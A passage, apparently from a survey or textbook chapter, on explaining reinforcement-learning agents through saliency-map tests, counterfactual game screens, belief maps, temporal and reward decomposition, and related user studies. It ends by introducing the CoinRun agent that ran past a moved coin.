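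Testing the prediction means changing the game, and it matters where the change is made. An Atari game keeps an internal record of where everything is, and draws a picture from it, and the network turns the picture into scores. Saliency methods alter the picture after the game has drawn it, which can produce an image that no state of the game would ever produce. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games, to alter the record itself and let the game draw the picture as usual. They distinguish three classes of intervention:

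| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blurring a patch |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention disturbs more than intended. If you teleport the player in a maze game to see how it reacts to a nearby enemy, you also change which passages it can enter, and either change could explain a new move. A semantics-preserving change avoids this problem. For example, a mirrored wall still has a tunnel, so an agent that responds to tunnels should respond to this one.

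### Three tests

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They checked three claims using gradient, blurring and object maps.

In the original frame, the map was bright around the tunnel in the wall of bricks. Sliding the wall sideways moved the tunnel but kept it intact. The brightness grew when the tunnel moved right and faded when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the bricks alone or the whole scene in other frames. The tunnel's salience depended heavily on where it was, not just on its being a tunnel.

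In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One explanation is that the agent uses the score as a clock. The game is predictable, so each score goes with a particular place on the route, and the agent could choose its next move based on the score. Researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

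The agents then earned different amounts of reward, typically because they died early, but the brightness of the score on the object maps changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object maps, and no stronger than 0.29 for any method. The change in saliency therefore accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

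Enemies close to the player seemed to light up more, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed only weak correlations between distance and saliency, and their sign varied from enemy to enemy, so a simple plot of the existing data was enough to cast doubt on the claim. The blurring maps did show a weak relation in the expected direction for all five enemies, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers changed the enemies' distance from the player, only one enemy kept a statistically significant correlation, of −0.13.

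### How far the result reaches

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration. A map can suggest what to test, but the explanation has to come from the test.

The maps themselves may still have been right. If the Breakout agent never learned anything about tunnels in general, its map should change when the tunnel moves, and the mistake was in how people interpreted it. In Amidar, the maps marked the score as important, and tampering with the score did hurt the agent, a dependence few people would have thought to look for. The maps could not show whether the agent used the score as a clock or was disrupted by an unusual number in the corner.

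In the tunnel and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured whether the saliency moved, but not whether the agent aimed at the new tunnel or fled from the enemy. To find out whether the agent aims at tunnels, someone would still have to count how often the ball goes toward them.

The evidence comes from two games and one kind of agent, a network without memory trained with one algorithm. Greydanus and colleagues used agents with memory, so the tunnel test does not directly refute their claim about their own Breakout agent. The 7% is the share of claims that anyone had tested further, not the share that was true. The study does not measure how often readings of heat maps are mistaken.

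But the conclusion doesn't depend on that number. People had been treating a bright patch as sufficient evidence for an explanation, and a few clear failures are enough to show that it isn't. Greydanus and colleagues themselves give a good example of the more modest use. Their maps of a weak Ms Pac-Man agent showed no sensitivity to the ghosts, so they looked at the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by one.

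### Scoring the maps

Newer work tries to measure how faithful a map is to the network. The most common measures are insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels from most to least salient, recording at each stage the probability of the action that the agent chose for the full picture. A good map should restore the choice quickly, so the score is the area under the probability curve.

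Suppose a Breakout frame has four parts, and the agent moves left with probability 0.2 on the blank picture and 0.9 on the full one. If the map ranks the ball first, adding the parts in that order might give probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for an area under the curve of 0.79. If it ranks the ball last, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, for an area of 0.31. Deletion instead removes the map's brightest pixels first, and a smaller area is better.

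In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) use both measures and a simpler one, the share of frames in which the agent picks the same action when it sees only the highlighted parts. They train a second network, VisionMask, to produce a map for each action. On Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its choice 95.9% of the time with VisionMask's maps and 16.9% with those of Greydanus and colleagues. In a driving simulator, the figures were much closer, at 98.1% and 92.7%. VisionMask should have some advantage on this measure, since its training rewards maps that preserve the agent's choice.

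The scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In an ablation on Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5% when Zuo and colleagues filled the gaps with the game's background and 51.7% when they filled them with black. Huber and colleagues had found much larger differences in Frostbite, where they compared random maps with maps made by covering patches in black. When the test also used black, the real maps scored 5.65 and the random maps 0.51, measured by the value of the chosen action. When the test used random noise, the random maps scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.56 for the real maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the altered patches and the choice of output as further sources of disagreement.

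A high score can also be less informative than it sounds. *DeepFaith* (2025) shows that several popular measures share the idea that the saliency of some pixels should rise and fall with the effect of altering them. It then trains an explainer to do well on such measures. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that a method may score well while depending little on the model it is supposed to explain, so it adds a test that scrambles the network's weights.

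Even a perfect score would not answer Atrey and colleagues' objection. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which makes maps for models that handle images and text, takes good insertion and deletion scores as a sign that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect on the output. That is fair, but the scores measure only the effects of changing pixels, and every change distorts the image. In the corridor, painting over the coin would probably affect policy C but not R, so a faithful map could help to tell them apart. It could not distinguish C from a policy that steps towards anything gold, because the maps for those two policies would look the same and both could have perfect scores.

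Zuo and colleagues come closer to a test of meaning by removing whole objects. Their Mario agent moved left, apparently to avoid a piranha plant, and the map highlighted the plant. When they removed the plant, the agent jumped right. They present this and two similar cases as examples, but do not report how often removing a highlighted object changes the action, or how often removing an object the map did not highlight also changes it. Over 89% of the 63 people they surveyed found the maps helpful for understanding the agent, but this measures how convincing the maps are rather than whether they are right.

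Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to Atrey's criticism in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency over each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over 50 fixed inputs, so they can compare numbers rather than interpret pictures. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the numbers must come from the network. They compare agents trained with four different algorithms, repeat their main results with other kinds of map, and then alter the game, for instance by recolouring the bricks in Breakout, to see which agents play worse. They found that differences in saliency accompanied measurable differences in behaviour. They accept that the saliency numbers alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, which is why they run the behavioural tests.

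## Counterfactual game screens: the smallest change that alters the action

A heat map marks the parts of a screen that matter to a policy but doesn't show how they would have to change to alter its action. A counterfactual explanation gives a state close to the current one in which the policy would act differently, and presents the difference between the two states as what mattered. If a Pac-Man agent turns back from a pill but would have carried on had the ghost been two cells further away, the explanation for the turn is the ghost's distance.

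Finding such a state is a minimisation problem. Given the present state s and another action a′, find the state s′ that

minimises distance(s, s′), subject to a′ being the policy's most probable action in s′

For a small example, let the Pac-Man policy use only two features: g, the number of cells to the ghost, and p, the number of cells to the pill. Its score for carrying on exceeds its score for turning back by 2g − p − 1. With the ghost 2 cells away and the pill 6, that comes to −3, so the agent turns back. Each of these changes raises it to +1:

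| Change | g | p | Cells changed | Same, with ghost cells counted triple | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost further away | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Pill closer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Some of each | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If we measure the size of a change in cells, the smallest change that alters the action involves the ghost. If moving the ghost counts triple, the smallest change involves the pill instead, and if we count the features changed, the two tie. The policy is the same in all three cases and depends on both features, so the choice of distance determines which feature appears in the explanation.

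### Drawing the altered screen

On an Atari screen the features are pixels, and a change too faint for a person to see can be enough to alter a network's output. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore trained an image model to draw altered screens that look like the game. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed the method further and tested it on more people. In outline, it works like this:

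1. Cut the trained policy network just before its last layer. The first part turns a screen into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns those into action probabilities.
2. Train an encoder to squeeze each screen into 16 numbers, and a generator to redraw the screen from those 16 numbers plus the action probabilities. A third network tries to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent it. The generator then has to rely on the probabilities for whatever in the picture goes with the choice of action.
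3. Train another encoder to compress the agent's 256 numbers into 128, arranged so that small moves among them lead to plausible internal states.
4. To make a counterfactual, start from the 128 numbers for the present screen and shift them gradually to reduce (squared distance from the start) + log(1 − probability of a′). Convert the result into action probabilities, and give these to the generator with the original 16 numbers.

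The second term in step 4 falls as a′ becomes more probable, so the method balances closeness to the original against the probability of a′ instead of strictly requiring the policy to choose a′.

In Q*bert, where the player hops between cubes to colour them, one altered screen showed a neighbouring cube as already coloured, and the agent's counterfactual move was to hop the other way. In Seaquest, one altered screen added an enemy on the left for the submarine to turn and shoot at. Another showed two submarines, which never appeared together in the training data.

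The method measures distance between the agent's internal numbers, not between screens. It raises the probability of a′ inside the network before drawing the picture, but it skips the important step of checking that the agent would choose a′ if it saw the finished picture.

### Finding the agent that could not see its ship

In the first study, 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated the realism of Space Invaders screens on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the model 1.93. After seeing ten counterfactuals, 15 people rated their understanding of the agent higher than before, 8 lower and 7 the same. This overall improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.098).

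In the 2021 study, Olson and colleagues asked participants to identify a flawed agent, a task with a right answer. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal average scores, but hid the ship from one of them by masking that part of the screen, so it could not see its own position. Sixty people played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and whether it could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then looked at ten screens per agent, each with an altered version and a picture highlighting the differences, and noted which objects the agent seemed to attend to. Finally, they saw a tally of their own notes and answered the original questions again.

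Half of the participants saw generated screens, and the other half saw real frames. To choose each real frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the nearest one in which the agent acted differently.

| | Generated screens | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the video | 17 of 30 (57%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Picked it after the explanations | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
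| Also named the ship as the flaw | 60% | 17% |

After seeing only the video, nobody had named the ship. The fall from 19 to 14 in the second group was not statistically significant, but the real frames clearly did not help much. The nearest recorded frame often differed in many ways, and sometimes the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

The generated screens did help people, though perhaps not for the reason the definition suggests. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed screens made by this method back to the agents. The intended action followed in only 18% of cases for the normal Space Invaders agent and 17% for the flawed one, and in no more than 28% for any of three Pac-Man agents. (The agents normally see the last four frames, and the researchers repeated the generated frame four times, so nothing in the test moved. That may have lowered the rates somewhat.)

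Most participants identified the flawed agent even though the pictures mostly failed as counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the method being good at leaving unchanged whatever the agent ignores. The ship stayed where it was in all the flawed agent's altered screens, so people could spot the one object that never changed. This is good evidence that the pictures reveal a blind spot, but much weaker evidence that they show the smallest change that alters an action.

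Huber and colleagues' own method uses the agent's choices more directly. They sort recorded screens by the action the agent took, then train a network to translate a screen from one group to another, much as image models turn horses into zebras. The translated screens produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. This is a large improvement, but 30% to 54% of the explanations were still wrong about the agent.

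### What sequences add

A game state can look very similar to the current one and still be unreachable from it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives a chess example in which someone asks when a certain move would have been best. A standard search finds a similar position, but no series of legal moves leads to it from the current one, so it is useless to a player who wants advice.

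Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search over sequences of actions rather than over states. They score each sequence by adding three quantities, and lower is better:

- its length, scaled to lie between 0 and 1
- 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions
- 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end

Say that 20 moves count as a length of 1. A four-move route that the agent would take with probability 0.6, and that leads to a′ nine times in ten, scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. A two-move route that always leads to a′, but that the agent would take with probability 0.05, scores 0.1 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.05. The longer route has the better, lower score because the agent would hardly ever take the shorter one.

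In a small grid game with a dragon to shoot, this search found a counterfactual in 75% of cases, and all of them obeyed the rules of the game and produced the intended action. GANterfactual-RL always produced a screen, but only 76% of its screens were possible in the game and only 58% changed the action as intended. In most of the cases where the search found nothing, a well-trained agent would never take the intended action from that position, so finding nothing was often correct.

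Sometimes a change to the agent's goal or priorities explains an action better than a change to the state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a passenger in a self-driving taxi that takes a longer route to collect someone else first. "If the goal had been to deliver you, it would have taken the shorter route" explains the detour better than any small change to the streets would. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin gives the similar case of a car that crashes because it weighted speed over safety.

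These explanations are better when one can test them. If the policy takes its goal as an input, one can easily do so by changing the goal and running the policy again. A network trained for a single goal has no such input. One could train a second network for a different goal, but its behaviour would show the effect of different training rather than the first network's goal.

Earlier actions are easier to change, and they may explain the current one. For example, an agent at a locked door without a key may turn away because of a choice it made ten moves before. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a version of RACCER that looks for changes in the agent's past instead of its future. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask what would happen if the agent kept to a different action for a while, or if a simple on-off controller replaced it.

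### Better doses and smoother landings

Many real tasks call for an amount, such as a dose of insulin, rather than a choice from a list. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded sequence of such actions and look for the most similar sequence that would have earned a higher return. They measure the distance between the original actions a and the alternatives a′ by

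D = sum over all steps of |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units adds about 1 to D, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.33 adds only about 0.1. To find good alternatives, they train a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, where λ sets how much a departure from the original costs.

In their example, a simulated diabetes patient's doses over one hour earned a return of 12.8. An alternative with D = 1.13 earned 13.7 and followed the rule of giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

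In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test cases, and for 82% when gravity varied. Running the original policy again did so for 61% and 50%, so the recorded return is not very hard to beat. When the researchers required the engines to stay off in certain states, the method did worse than the rerun, at 31% and 42%. For the diabetes patients, they also compared the gain in return with the extra change in dosing, both relative to the rerun. The gain was proportionally larger in 67% of cases with one patient and 86% with several. Dong notes in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that the method applies the distance penalty only at the end of a sequence, which may give training too little guidance in long tasks.

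The alternative doses come from a new policy, so they don't explain why the old one chose the doses it did, though a doctor might well want to know which doses would have worked better. The same limitation applies to *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), which looks for the fewest altered actions that would reach a target return even under the least favourable model of the environment.

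### What follows from a flipped action

The Pac-Man table contained a tie, and ties are common. Policy C from the corridor steps towards the coin. With the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 7, the smallest change that makes the agent step left is a total of four cells of movement, which can be made in four ways: move the coin to cell 3, or move the agent to cell 5, 6 or 7 and the coin to the cell just left of it. *BXRL* (2026) warns of the same problem in searches for the smallest change to a whole policy, where different starting points may lead to different answers.

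One reply is to list all the smallest changes. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for small environments by searching outwards from the present state, one unit of change at a time, until the action changes. When a trained taxi agent was about to pick up a passenger, moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger to another stop changed the action, and only a change of destination left it the same. In the corridor, the full list is more informative than any one change because it shows that all four put the coin on the agent's left. For policy R, which always steps right, the search would go through all 42 arrangements without finding a change that alters the action. The list still depends on which features the user chooses and how the user counts changes, and for raw pixels it would be very hard to compute or read.

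A second worry is that the altered state may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, as with the two submarines. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) reports that trained agents generalised badly to altered states of the game Amidar. Lee concludes that such networks are not designed to support counterfactual reasoning, and instead compares the agent with a baseline policy.

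Gajcin and Dusparic would avoid such states by considering only those the agent can reach. Elashkin and Grumberg include unreachable states to test the policy in situations it would not normally meet. The corridor example supports including them, because the agent cannot move the coin, so a search limited to reachable states could never tell R from C. The picture with two submarines is a problem because it breaks the rules of the game. One can avoid this by altering the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did.

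People find it hard to get from the features an agent uses to the goal it pursues. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked people which objects mattered most to each. Participants scored 1.65 out of 3 with Huber's counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 0.8 with none. Yet neither kind of counterfactual made people significantly better at choosing which agent should play for points or for survival. Gajcin and Dusparic found something similar when they compared RACCER's explanations with GANterfactual-RL's. People who saw RACCER's predicted more of an agent's actions (76% against 71%), but fewer of them picked the agent with a given preference (53% against 59%).

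Huber and colleagues reply that choosing an agent also takes knowledge of the game, since people tend to assume that the agent that survives longest scores most. That is fair, but it can't be the full explanation, because the smallest change can also fail to distinguish two agents. An agent that avoids death and an agent that always turns back from anything ghost-shaped would both carry on if the ghost were further away. A blue ghost, which is harmless in Pac-Man, could separate them, but a search for the smallest change stops as soon as moving the ordinary ghost is enough to change the action.

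## Explaining an action by the outcome it was expected to bring

Moving the ghost can show that a Pac-Man agent's turn depends on the ghost's distance, but not what the turn was meant to achieve. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) cite the psychologist Malle's estimate that about 70% of people's everyday explanations of each other's actions refer to what someone intended. They propose explaining an agent's action in a similar way, by the future states that gave the action its high value. Saulières counts 17 works that explain actions by their expected outcomes.

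### Two futures with the same value

Yau and colleagues' method is for agents that have no separate actor, but estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. The easiest approach would be to train such an agent as usual and work out afterwards what it expected. They argue that this is impossible in general, and give a small example. The agent can go to room A or room B, and then leave by one of two exits with these rewards:

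| | Upper exit | Lower exit |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 2 | 1 |
| Room B | 1 | 2 |

Without discounting, going to A is worth 2 because the agent can then take the upper exit, and going to B is also worth 2 because it can then take the lower one. Since the two values are equal, a reader can't tell from the value which exit the agent expects to take.

The example in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves less than the paper claims. Anyone who knows the layout and can read the values inside the rooms can see that the agent would leave A by the upper exit. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that reconstruction sometimes fails. The same reviewer asked what the method adds beyond running the agent forward and recording where it goes.

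The argument is stronger for an agent trained under different conditions from those it now acts in. Suppose it values an action at 5. It may have learned this from records in which the action always earned a reward of 5, or from records in which it earned 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The stored value is the same in both cases, and running the agent forward shows the rewards the action earns now, not those in the records.

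### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information while the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard training method, keeps a table Q of action values. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the method updates the table like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

Here a* is the best action in s′, and η is the fraction of the error to correct. Alongside Q, they keep what they call a belief map, H. For each action, it lists how many times the agent should expect to be in each later state and take each action there. The update is the same, except that it counts a visit instead of a reward:

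H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η × (one visit to (s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Suppose η is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the agent twice goes to room A and takes the upper exit, which gives a reward of 2. After the first run, the value of taking that exit is 1, halfway from 0 to 2, and the map for that action contains half a visit to the exit. On the second run, the value of going to A rises to 0.5, and the map for going to A gains a quarter of a visit to the upper exit. Multiplying that quarter by the reward of 2 gives 0.5, which matches the value. With more runs, the quarter-visit grows towards a full visit and the value towards 2.

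This match always holds if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and the action. Each update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions in both tables, so it preserves any existing match. A neural network starts with random weights, so the match may not hold at the start of training and the proof doesn't apply. For such agents, Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate the map, with no guarantee that it will match.

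They tried the method on three small tasks. In blackjack, the map for drawing another card at a total of 10 showed the agent continuing to draw until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as 10. They also trained a poor agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21 after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped too early. This is the most persuasive result, because simulating the agent in the real game would not have revealed that error.

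When the agent balanced a pole on a cart, the simulation produced the same path every time, but the map spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the cart's position and speed. In a taxi game, the map at first showed several routes, which narrowed to one as the taxi approached its goal. Yau and colleagues describe two of the taxi's options as equally good, although the agent's own values for them were 7.71 and 7.08.

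The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked for evidence that agents' expectations differ from the real environment in realistic cases, not just constructed ones. Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that the maps reflect an intention, and suggested building an agent with a known intention or using the maps to change an agent's behaviour. Yau and colleagues accept that the method suits small problems best.

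### When the rewards should arrive

One can also split a value by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The small difference hides two very different futures:

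| | Now | 1 step on | 2 steps on | 3 steps on | 4 steps on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. Towers and colleagues retrained Atari agents to output a list of the rewards they expected over time and to choose actions by the list's total. The new agents scored at least as well as the old ones in three games. In Seaquest, the lists for firing and for waiting differed only in that one reward came slightly later after waiting, which suggests that an agent that waited would fire soon afterwards. However, the lists describe only the new agents' expectations, and an old agent may have reached similar scores with different ones.

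Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, keep the policy unchanged and learn to predict what will happen if the agent continues to follow it. In their example, a taxi uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, it will probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps, but with 9 units it will probably refuel first and take 18 steps or more. The forecasts had a mean squared error below 0.001 against exact calculations, but the largest single errors in probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.78.

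This is consistent with Yau and colleagues' argument, because Ruggeri and colleagues recover the policy's actual consequences, not what the agent learned to expect. Those consequences are probably more useful to a user who wants to know where the taxi will go. The comparison is also a simple counterfactual test, since only the fuel changed.

### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Many rewards are sums of different things, such as progress, damage and fuel. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate value estimate for each kind and choose the action with the highest total. The numbers below are invented for a spacecraft that can fire its engine or do nothing:

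| Kind of reward | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing safely | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Crashing | −10 | −25 | +15 |
| Fuel | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Total | 18 | 5 | +13 |

The totals show only that firing is better by 13. The parts show that fuel counts against firing and the other two kinds of reward count for it. When there are many kinds of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues give what they call a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the only disadvantage is fuel, at 12, and the lower risk of crashing outweighs it by itself, so the explanation can leave out the landing bonus.

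The parts are only informative if they describe the same future. An earlier method, HRA, trained each part as if the agent would afterwards do whatever was best for that kind of reward. In a grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its estimates for walking into the wall included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although taking the treasure would end the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the best total, and they prove that this converges to the correct parts when the estimates are stored in a table. Their neural version came very close to the correct values in the grid world, where they could calculate them.

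Their most useful finding was that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the trained agent's choices in Lunar Lander. The designers had added these rewards for behaviour such as approaching the landing pad. The risk of crashing had little influence, even near the ground. Potential-based shaping leaves the differences between action values unchanged, so such a large contribution suggests either that the shaping was not potential-based or that the estimates were wrong.

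Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that reward decomposition requires knowing the kinds of reward before training and doesn't show which features of the state produced each part. A large estimate for crashing, for example, might depend on the craft's speed, its angle or something irrelevant. The parts also make it tempting to say that the policy has an aim. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to turn the parts into sentences, and one of its answers describes a controller's action as "primarily aimed at" reducing the error in one tank's water level because that error dominated the reward.

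### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether reward decomposition helps people who are not experts in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent chose which quarter of the map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. The 124 participants saw 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. For each action, the bars showed how much reward of each kind was expected, and each bar had its own saliency maps. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

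| Comparison of the final descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | Better with both (p = 0.005) |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who didn't | Better with bars (p = 0.012) |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | Somewhat better with maps (p = 0.086) |

Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Part of the gain may come from how the answers were marked, since participants got credit for mentioning that the agent maximised its score. The researchers had told participants that the bars were the agent's prediction of its future score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score had seen the bars.

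People can learn to describe an agent better without getting better at predicting its decisions. In this study, predictions did not clearly improve, and no group got better over time. In three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. The group that saw both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because they missed how much the agent's own health mattered.

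Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it attacked an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. During training it had sometimes attacked at random to explore, and the training method based its estimates on that more reckless behaviour. The bars showed those estimates accurately, but the estimates were wrong about what the trained agent would do.

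### Keeping the action or keeping the reward

Many heat maps are meant to show the parts of a picture that preserve the agent's action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, call this action matching. They argue that it explains the network rather than the agent, because the agent was trained to earn rewards. A car can avoid a collision by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15 and get the same reward. They think an explanation should leave out whatever accounts for that difference.

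Their method, RL-in-RL, instead looks for the parts of the picture that preserve the reward. A new network produces a mask that hides parts of the picture, and the fixed policy chooses an action from what remains. The new network is trained to keep the resulting reward close to the original while hiding as much of the picture as it can. The researchers treat the environment's reward function as unknown, so they can't calculate how a small change to the mask would affect the reward. They therefore train the new network by reinforcement learning as well.

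One experiment compared action matching with RL-in-RL on a simulated car that earned rewards for driving quickly on the right side of its lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow middle line and the right white line, while RL-in-RL mostly highlighted the right white line. When the lines were removed one at a time, the car's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right line.

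This is good evidence that the yellow line matters little to the return, but it may still matter to the steering. Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that it does, because masks reproduced the policy's actions less well when the yellow line was missing and better when the road had two extra yellow lines. If the line makes the car steer by 0.12 instead of 0.15, it is a reason for that choice in the sense used here, even if both values are equally good. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict actions, and hope that the two approaches will complement each other.

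Two of their other arguments seem weaker. They trained a policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They conclude that the highlighting was false, but a network may well respond to something it never saw in training. They also imagine an agent that moves right both when the game is to catch balls and when it is to avoid them, and object that action matching would explain both moves the same way. If the same network plays both games, that is the correct result, because only the rules have changed.

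Preserving the reward also works poorly when there is little reward to preserve. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps have a nonzero reward. At most other steps, the immediate reward would probably be zero whatever the agent did, so a mask that hid the whole screen would preserve it. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, which should help. With ten steps, the driving maps highlighted the same kinds of line, but further ahead.

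Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, propose a way to settle much of this disagreement. They separate an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often confused them. For each, they measure a feature's influence by its Shapley value, which is the average difference that adding the feature makes across every possible order of adding the features. An analysis could then correctly find that the yellow line has a large influence on the car's behaviour and almost none on its outcomes.

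### Whether the expectation drives the choice

An expected outcome is a reason for an action only if changing the expectation would change the action. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents pass this test because they add up the estimates for each component of the reward and choose the action with the highest total. In the spacecraft table, overwriting the crash estimate for firing with −30 would lower the total for firing to −2, so the agent would do nothing instead. The estimate may still not match the real danger, since a craft trained over flat ground might produce the same estimate above a crater.

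Yau and colleagues' belief map, H, correctly records how an action got its value in training, but it does not show that the agent predicts anything when it acts. The agent chooses by comparing the values in Q and would act the same if someone deleted H. In the maze with the key and the door, if someone bricked up the door, the map's entry for stepping towards the key would still include a visit to the door until the agent learned otherwise.

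An agent could, however, recalculate its values from the map. If the reward at the upper exit of room A fell from 2 to 0.5, multiplying the expected visits by the new rewards would give a value of 0.5 for going to A and 2 for going to B. The agent would switch to B as soon as it knew the new reward, and the expected visit to the exit would then be a reason for its choice.

When a separate actor chooses the action, it may not rely on the same information as the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics with separate networks consistently extracted different information from the environment. When they share a network, features that are good for predicting returns may be poor for choosing actions, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

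The critic also influences which situations the agent explores in training, but the trained actor may not follow the critic's estimates. Researchers have measured disagreement between the two in the game CoinRun. Value estimates decoded from language models also need to be tested, by changing the estimate and seeing whether the action changes accordingly.

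## CoinRun: an agent that seemed to want the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching enemies, buzzsaws or lava. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. One group of researchers looked inside an agent for this game and found a feature that responded to coins and raised the critic's estimate. Another group moved the coin, and both their own agents and the first group's published model mostly ran past it.

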